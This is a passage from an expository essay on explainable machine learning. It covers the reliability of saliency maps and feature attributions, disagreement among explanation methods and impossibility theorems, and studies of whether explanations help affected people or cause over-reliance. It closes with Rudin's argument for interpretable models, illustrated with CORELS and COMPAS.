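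*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each attribution. Attributions can still be useful, but a bank that tells Ben that debt was "62.5% responsible" for his refusal (25 points out of 40), without naming the reference, has given him a precise figure with no clear meaning.

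### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Attributions for images usually take the form of a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether such maps depend on what a network has learned:

- *Random weights.* They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change substantially.
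- *Random labels.* They shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a properly trained network.

They ran the tests on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. GradCAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

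Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new maps, counting whether each pixel pushed the output up or down, dropped to zero almost immediately. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for a good explanation. The maps that failed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

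*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these results. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed the checks. The outcome depends partly on the task. When an image contains only one object, a method that merely traces outlines can look right by accident.

The problem has not gone away. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, applied the random-weights test to 40 apple images. With the final layer randomized, GradCAM's maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, while SmoothGrad's maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.75. SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in the random-labels test in 2018. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a newer method called SplitLRP had a correlation of about 1.00 after the network's last three layers were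 randomized.

A developer therefore cannot rely on a method's reputation and needs to run the test on the model in question. Even a map that depends on the model can misdescribe it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops the comparison with random networks into a formal statistical test, but calls passing it a low bar.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods to understand models and to explain them to customers and managers. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against refusing.

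They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets:

- *Criminal records.* The models used seven inputs, such as age and number of previous crimes, to predict the risk scores that COMPAS had given to 4,937 defendants. On the neural network, for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two rankings of inputs were negatively correlated.
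- *News articles.* In most comparisons, two methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.
- *Photographs.* LIME and SHAP largely agreed when both worked with large patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked pixel by pixel, had almost nothing in common (0.001).

A fourth dataset, on credit applicants in Germany, produced stronger disagreement than the criminal records, possibly because it had 20 inputs rather than seven.

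In a separate survey, 14 people said they came across such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners lacked a principled way to resolve disagreements, is based on these 14 people, so it is only a rough estimate.

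Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, as Ben's two attributions show. The greater worry is a company that doesn't know why its methods disagree, because it can then choose the answer it likes and sincerely believe it.

The choice of model adds to the problem. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially when the models are of different types. Two banks could therefore make the same decision about Ben and give him different reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank them in a way that is always faithful, stable and complete. If two correlated inputs matter equally, which one ranks higher is nearly random, and retraining the model may reverse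 the order.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) assigns credit to groups of inputs, so that closely related inputs need not compete for it. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for types of input on which different explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would help a bank, but explanations that agree are not necessarily faithful, because two methods can share the same error.

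### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues identified a limit that applies even when everyone uses the same method and reference. Their main theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. It is linear if, when inputs affect the score separately, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

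Suppose a network scores applicants on income alone. An applicant earning €30,000 scores 40 and the reference applicant, earning €50,000, scores 50, so completeness requires income's share to be −10. Many networks could produce those two scores. In one, the score might rise steadily with income. In another, it might fall to 20 at €35,000 before climbing to 50. A €5,000 pay rise would help the applicant under the first network and hurt them under the second, yet income's share is −10 in both.

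The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose someone wants to use a share to decide between two accounts of how the model responds to small changes in an input, for example that more income raises the score or that it lowers it. However they read the share, the following holds:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

These are the chances, guaranteed across all the models in question, of accepting the first account when it is true and rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of interpreting the share can guarantee a better combination.

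The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and at least some of the reference data lies outside the range of small changes being considered. Second, the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and attributions are reliable for them. Because the theorem concerns guarantees across a family of models, it does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular bank's network.

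Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For each dataset they trained 10 networks and tested explanations of 20 examples per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images.

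Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the criticism to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are uninformative about the smooth functions that many networks compute. Learning that Ben would have been approved with average debt rules out some networks, but the remaining ones can be just as complicated on all other inputs.

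They also show that explanations become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually. In some cases, it is enough to guarantee that an explanation holds for all applicants within a certain range of the one who received it. A bank might certify, for instance, that the same explanation applies to everyone whose income and debt are within 10% of Ben's.

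Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions. That may be too strict. Article 86 concerns a single decision, and Ben can contest his refusal without learning how the network treats everyone else. Their standard is more appropriate for a regulator, who needs to know how the network treats everyone. The standard also matters if Ben wants to plan ahead, because his income may have changed slightly by the time he has paid off his debt.

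### Answering a narrow, stated question

Some critics have concluded from such results that organisations should stop using these methods for high-stakes decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. Defenders reply that the methods fail mainly when people expect them to explain a model in general.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares an explanation to a statistic such as an average. An average leaves out almost everything about a dataset, but nobody calls it unfaithful, because people know what question it answers. An explanation method can be useful in the same way if its users know which question it answers and do not use it for others. Counterfactuals meet this condition because it is clear which questions they can and cannot answer.

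Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions mostly fail this test. Users want to know which inputs were "important", but the methods give such different answers that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The reply is therefore a much better defence of counterfactuals than of SHAP. Ben's Shapley values divide the 40 points precisely between income and debt by averaging over both orders, but he is unlikely to have wanted to know how the points divide in that way.

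There is also evidence that attributions capture something real:

- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanations of a small text model on 100 examples. Deleting the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest changed the output more than deleting random words, or words chosen by testing them one at a time.
- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME each had a violation rate of 6% in a faithfulness test on Californian housing data. On wine data, whose chemical measurements are correlated, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.
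- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's shares with the effects of directly altering 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, but SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

These results are good enough for an engineer looking for clues, who can check each one and discard the false leads, but not for a letter to an applicant, who will probably take the stated reason as fact and cannot check it.

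### How to settle a dispute over faithfulness

Suppose Ben's bank says its explanation is faithful and a consumer group says it is not. They might agree to test it and still get opposite results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how much the output changes. Another keeps only those inputs and measures how close the output stays to the original.

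Suppose a missed payment appears in two credit files. Either record alone lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, and having both lowers it no further. Low income lowers it by another 5 points. Removing the first file changes nothing because the second is still there, while removing low income changes the score by 5 points, so low income looks like the better explanation. If the bank instead keeps only one factor, the first file brings the score within 5 points of the real one, while low income leaves it 30 points away, so the missed payment looks like the better explanation. Both measurements are correct, but "the missed payment was enough to cause the refusal" is a different claim from "without this record, the decision would have changed".

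Shanklin and colleagues conclude that before a test can show whether an explanation is right, testers must justify which altered inputs they compare with the original, what result would count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can narrow these choices. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give when it refuses a loan, and found that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

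The bank and the consumer group could therefore proceed as follows:

1. They rewrite the explanation as a prediction about the model, such as "with average debt and everything else unchanged, the network would have approved Ben".
2. Before seeing any results, they agree on the altered inputs to try and on how many failures would refute the explanation. The inputs should describe people who could exist. If Ben's debt falls, for instance, his monthly repayments should fall too.
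3. An independent examiner runs these inputs through the exact version of the network that refused Ben.

Here the examiner would get a score of 40, and the explanation would hold. The rival claim, that average income would have been enough, would fail with a score of 30. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend testing the model directly, by running it many times once the question is clear. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could show with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, provided its output changes only gradually.

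The examiner needs access to the network. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that when a model has many inputs, outsiders who see only its decisions and explanations usually cannot check whether the explanations are accurate. Each explanation applies to such a narrow range of inputs that it covers hardly any other applicants. A model can also be built to give misleading explanations, so a company's own assurance is not enough in a serious dispute.

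In Ana's case, the firm could mark her job as current, run the stored version of the network once more and see the score rise above 60%. It would not need LIME or SHAP, but somebody would first have to suspect the date. Attributions could raise that suspicion by listing "employment gap" as a main factor for many applicants who had jobs.

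## Whether explanations reach and help the people they are meant for

An attribution that lists "employment gap" as a main factor would help Ana only if it reached someone who knew she had a job. Ana knows, and a recruiter could see it on her form. Engineers are the people most likely to see such an explanation, but those at the software firm have no reason to open her application.

### The Partnership's interview study

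In 2019 the Partnership on AI set out to learn how organisations use explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reported on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations.

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led these interviews. Most of the data scientists wanted help finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 inputs and suspected that five would work equally well. Others wanted to know when new data had drifted away from the training data, or needed evidence for the internal audits that financial regulation requires. Some also had to satisfy customers. One company wanted to "show your work" when it decided on applications,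 and another had to answer complaints.

The other thirty or so people worked at about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership, and described how they used explanations. Around half were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives. The case studies identify organisations only by letter, so outsiders cannot tell which members did what.

Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values, and engineers were the most common audience. In the eight selected uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, explanations went to engineers in five and to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in three, but never to the person the decision was about. No interviewee had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, which a regulator looking for discrimination would need.

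Engineers did benefit. One company, which analysed video of drivers' faces, found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Finding such faults is part of a builder's duty. But the arguments from self-advocacy and from power require explanations that reach people outside the organisation, and these were rare, even in a group made up mostly of Partnership members. One research scientist said that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, but at some organisations it had become a box to tick.

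Bhatt and colleagues concluded that most explanations do not serve "end users". Their definition of the term includes a loan officer who acts on a score, but the end users in their case studies are borrowers and drivers. The finding therefore applies more clearly to people affected by a system than to staff, some of whom did see explanations.

The Partnership on AI wrote in *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* that the methods in use were "not yet up to the task" of improving transparency and accountability for people outside the organisations using them. It added that this mattered for governance because policymakers were turning to explanations as a remedy for many ethical problems.

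### A lender, an insurer and a health programme

Organisation A helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. The institutions' data scientists trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Before launch, risk analysts used its Shapley values to check that it relied on the same factors a person would. Loan officers could see the values too. Customer support staff could in principle have used them to tell a borrower, for example, that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". But borrowers were not yet given these explanations as reasons for a decision, although Organisation A hoped they eventually would be.

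Like the share for Ben's debt, that figure means little without a reference. Still, the borrower would have learned from the sentence that age counted, and could then have objected or checked that the lender had the right date of birth.

Organisation F, which worked on insurance, wanted to show drivers how it had priced people similar to them. It used influence functions, a method that estimates which training examples most affected a given output. The calculation was too slow to use with customers. When the organisation ran it anyway, many of the influential examples were outliers, drivers with such unusual records that they affected the price for everyone. The method may have worked correctly, but it would often have shown customers these outliers instead of drivers similar to them. Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential examples, but only one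 had deployed them.

Organisation C was working on a method that it hoped would flag errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and use counterfactuals to tell applicants how to correct them. Such explanations would have suited Ana, but at the time of the study they were for the organisation's engineers, who could also use the method to compare how robust different models were.

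### Why organisations kept explanations to themselves

The interviewees described several obstacles:

- *No agreed purpose.* Organisations had no method for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and researchers rarely specified what theirs were for.
- *Spurious correlations.* Models pick up patterns that have no causal basis, and explanations that reveal them look wrong to experts. Some organisations had an expert vet explanations before users could see them.
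- *Delay.* Some methods took too long to run while a customer waited.
- *Implausible counterfactuals.* Many programs struggled to find changes that a real person could make.
- *Privacy.* An explanation can give away information about the training data or the model. Three organisations raised the issue of data privacy.

Some of these reasons for withholding an explanation are better than others. Delay is a problem for an instant insurance quote, but Ana could have waited a day. Privacy justifies withholding other people's records from a driver, but not her own. Spurious correlations are a poor reason for silence, since someone turned down because a model relied on an irrelevant pattern has an especially strong claim to know. An organisation may reasonably hold back an explanation that it suspects is unfaithful, but it then has to find out whether the explanation or the model is at fault. An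 expert who rejects an explanation just because it looks odd may hide a fault in the model.

Bhatt and colleagues recommended that organisations take three steps before choosing a method:

1. Identify who will receive the explanation.
2. Ask these people what they would need in order to understand, trust or contest the output.
3. Establish what they will do with the explanation, for example check a single result or suggest changes to the model.

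The organisation should then consult the same people again. If the supermarket chain had asked rejected applicants what they needed, some would surely have asked to see the data behind their score. But the organisation chooses whom to consult, and if it names only its own engineers, it has followed the steps without helping anyone outside.

### The workshop of February 2020

The Partnership then invited 33 people from five countries to a one-day workshop in New York. Fifteen developed machine learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*). Participants first tried to define explainability in mixed groups, then discussed finance, healthcare, media and social services.

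Participants broadly agreed that an explanation should be a summary for a particular person, setting and goal. One policymaker found the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it was only about exposing the insides of models, with no clear objective. Participants also agreed that there was no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and they wanted rigorous experiments with people, which were rare.

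Workshop participants also discussed what happens after someone receives an explanation. In one example, a program for rental applications tells people why it turned them down. Participants expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the reasons to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being refused. They concluded that developers should involve affected people in the design. The workshop's list of roles includes no tenants, patients or borrowers, although some of the 12 participants from non-profits may have spoken for them.

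A participant from a civil society organisation described government officials who check whether farmers comply with the rules. Officials who cannot override a model's prediction in an individual case come to doubt that the model is useful. An explanation that exposes a mistake does little to help people who have no power to correct it.

The Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* also recommended that organisations show how uncertain a model is, so that people know when to step in. Participants warned that this is difficult because many networks' confidence figures do not match how often the networks are right.

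A participant from a financial institution said that data scientists were not asking for training in explanation methods and would pay attention only when they had to. This is an argument for legal duties such as those in the GDPR, because organisations are free to ignore the Partnership's recommendations.

### Whether the picture has changed

These findings describe 2019 and early 2020, before most organisations used large language models. More recent studies are small and cover other groups, but their results are mostly similar.

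Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations about the programs that recommend articles. One of the nine was the BBC, a member of the Partnership. No organisation said it used explanation algorithms, though one interviewee thought the engineers there "probably use everything". Three organisations used internal dashboards to show editors what the system was doing. Two had decided against explanations for readers, and several interviewees doubted that readers wanted them. At one organisation, only one person, a student, had asked about the recommendations in the first year.

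Low demand for explanations matters less for news than for jobs or loans, because a poor recommendation does a reader little harm. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* also found that people do not naturally take to explanations in everyday applications. But people rarely ask about a system they do not know exists, so a lack of questions is weak evidence that they are content, particularly where the stakes are higher.

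For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. Respondents could name more than one intended audience, and 21 named machine learning specialists, 17 experts in other fields and 10 non-experts. These projects seem aimed more at outsiders than those in the Partnership's results, but 24 of the 34 respondents were academics, and the intended audiences may not have received any explanations. Only three respondents mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal. Fifteen had found it hard to explain the results to end users, and the same number did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Even so, 26 said the method had helped significantly or moderately.

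Specialists in language software were less satisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used.

People who want to explain an AI system to outsiders may not be able to. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes two experiments in which 194 participants in a graduate course designed explanations for the users of an AI-powered medical device. Most could produce technical explanations with standard software, but they often failed to consider how people would use the explanations in practice. The experiments also examined whether policy guidance would help, and the paper concludes that policy alone is probably not enough.

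None of these studies focuses on lenders, insurers or employers, where practice may have improved because the law now requires more than it did in 2019. The studies do show that people who build AI systems still find it easier to produce explanations for colleagues than for the public.

### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations shown to an organisation's decision-makers are meant to help them follow good advice and spot bad advice.

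Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier experiments that seemed to support this. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a model that explained its advice, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have improved just by copying the model more often, and always copying it would have worked better still.

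Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer with a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, chosen by either LIME or an expert. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Each condition had around 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers and learned after each answer whether it was right.

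On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, which was also better than the model alone. Adding highlights from LIME gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages hide opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions, where explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, which is called *over-reliance*. On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, people who saw explanations did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence figure, possibly because most people noticed its obvious mistakes and learned to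 rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

The experiment is a limited guide to hiring or medicine. The participants were not experts, and the arguments for the logic questions came from a test-preparation book and one of the researchers, so they didn't describe anything the model had done. That part of the experiment showed that a plausible argument persuades people. The immediate feedback probably helped participants notice the model's errors, but a recruiter gets no such feedback on rejected applicants.

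### Why average accuracy can mislead

Some arithmetic shows how an explanation can raise accuracy while making errors harder to catch. Suppose a recruiter decides whether to interview each applicant, and a network recommends yes or no. The share of correct decisions is:

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations that the recruiter follows, and r is the share of wrong ones that the recruiter rejects. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an explanation makes the recruiter more inclined to agree with it:

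| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 90% of 80 = 72 | 50% of 20 = 10 | 82 |
| With an explanation | 95% of 80 = 76 | 35% of 20 = 7 | 83 |

The recruiter makes one more correct decision in total, so the explanation would look like a small success in a study that measured only accuracy. But the recruiter now accepts 13 of the network's errors instead of 10. If Ana is one of the three extra cases, she loses the interview because of the explanation. The more often a model is right, the more an explanation can raise average accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the model.

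### Clinicians and biased advice

Doctors might do better than people recruited online. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

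Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also receive explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and 231 to receive no explanations.

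Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up less than two thirds of the 11.3 points lost.

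The heatmaps showed what the model was relying on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for one patient highlighted bones, whose density is a sign of age, and no part of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Jabbour commented that clinicians first have to understand what an explanation means. A faithful explanation can therefore fail because its reader does not know how to interpret it.

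This challenges the view, common in medicine, that explanations protect patients by giving experts reasons to disagree. The AMA's policy relies on that view, as did American regulators when they asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. The experiment does not refute the policy, because a heatmap is a much cruder explanation than the one in the AMA's antibiotics example. But developers who offer heatmaps as a safeguard against bias need evidence that clinicians can use them that way.

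### Favourable results

Some experiments do find benefits. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians improved most over their baseline when given a standard model with heatmaps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. In the formula above, p was 1, so anything that persuaded participants to follow the advice would have made them more accurate. The paper acknowledges that incorrect advice could have different effects.

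*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the map did not significantly improve it further.

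In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise saw counterfactual explanations, LIME or a third method. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This fits Bordt and colleagues' argument that people can tell which question a counterfactual answers, but it does not show that participants would have made better decisions.

The evidence that explanations help is clearer when people use them to judge a model as a whole, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies. A clinician treating a patient has a different task and usually sees one explanation at a time. A hospital might therefore get more from the same heatmaps if specialists reviewed a few hundred of them before anyone used the model on patients. Such a review could have revealed the model's reliance on bones.

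### Which outcome to measure

Whether an explanation works depends on its purpose, but researchers often measure whatever is easiest. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted their explanations to increase trust, but only four had tested them in a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also classified 617 research papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024, with the help of a language model, and found that 11% included a user study.

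Trust is the wrong measure of whether explanations help people. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the best-liked explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence figure, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. A company that aims for trust will also count it as a success when people trust a bad model, although more trust is good only when the model is reliable.

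Accuracy is a better measure for a hospital that wants to know whether patients will get correct diagnoses more often. But as the example of the recruiter shows, researchers need to report it separately for cases where the model's advice is right and cases where it is wrong. For people who oversee a model, such as recruiters, clinicians or engineers, the most important measure is how many of its errors they catch. Explanations should be compared with a simpler safeguard, such as a confidence figure, which did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

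Explanations for affected people should be judged by how many of those who received a wrong decision challenge it and get it corrected. Ana does not need to trust the network or predict its next output. Whether she succeeds also depends on things no explanation method controls, such as whether the supermarket chain reads her complaint and whether anyone there can reverse the refusal. Researchers should also check who succeeds, as the workshop's example of rental applications suggests, because an explanation that helps only people with brokers or lawyers leaves most of the problem in place.

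None of the experiments described here measured whether people successfully challenged a decision. The supermarket chain could measure this at modest cost. It could take past refusals in which the program had misread a date and randomly send each applicant a Shapley explanation, a counterfactual or a copy of the data behind the score. It would then count how many in each group reported the mistake and got an interview, and the group sent the data might well do best.

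## The views that models should be readable, or proven reliable instead

Ana's blank date caused trouble partly because nobody could read the network and partly because the software firm had tested it only on complete files. Critics who reject after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions disagree about which of these problems to fix. Some want organisations to use readable models, which need no separate explanation. Others, mostly writing about medicine, would allow opaque models if careful testing proves them reliable.

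### Why a perfect explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. To explain a whole opaque model, researchers usually build a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation is perfect, an organisation can use the simpler model instead. Otherwise, the simpler model is sometimes wrong about what the opaque one does. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their own decision is among those.

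Even an imitation that gives the same outputs as the original may compute them differently. Rudin's example is the bail program COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can match the scores of a program that never uses it. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

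The argument works against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but less well against a narrow statement about one case. "With average debt, the network would have approved Ben" can be completely true without replacing the network. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals leave out how hard a change would be for the applicant. One borrower may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender does not know which. This is a good objection if Ben wants to plan his next application, but it hardly matters if he only wants to check whether the bank had his debt right.

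### A three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's case also depends on readable models being accurate enough to use. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, tested this on the data that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, produced this model for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

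1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer found it by searching for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

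The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so classifies at least one more case in every hundred correctly. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total, so its users know they have not missed a better one.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues counted 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. On people left out of the training data, CORELS's rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by about two percentage points between test groups, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Turning ten scores into a yes or no discards some of the information in them, and the comparison covers a single county. Still, there is no sign that using more than 130 questions made COMPAS more accurate than rule lists that use three facts about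 a defendant.

Both tools are wrong about a third of the time, which is a poor basis for keeping anyone in jail. The list also shares the racial disparity that ProPublica found in COMPAS, wrongly predicting arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Critics can read the list and argue about whether a court should count past arrests in this way, without first having to guess what it counts, as they do with COMPAS.

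A short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three answers. Such mistakes have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. Readability does not prevent all of them, since officials have miscalculated even a public risk score with only nine inputs.

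Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complex for people to read. Rudin sees a commercial reason for the secrecy, since a company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a law forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. The supermarket chain could have asked the software firm for that figure before buying Ana's network.

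### Why many models can be equally accurate

Rudin argues that we should expect such a short list to exist when the outcome depends heavily on things the data do not record. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical files and 700 of them repay. No model that uses only the files can predict more than 700 of the outcomes correctly. A complicated model can memorise which of the 1,000 repaid, but this won't help it predict the next 1,000.

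When chance limits everyone in this way, many different models come close to the limit. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to accept, say one percentage point. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, because simple formulas can often closely approximate complicated ones. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

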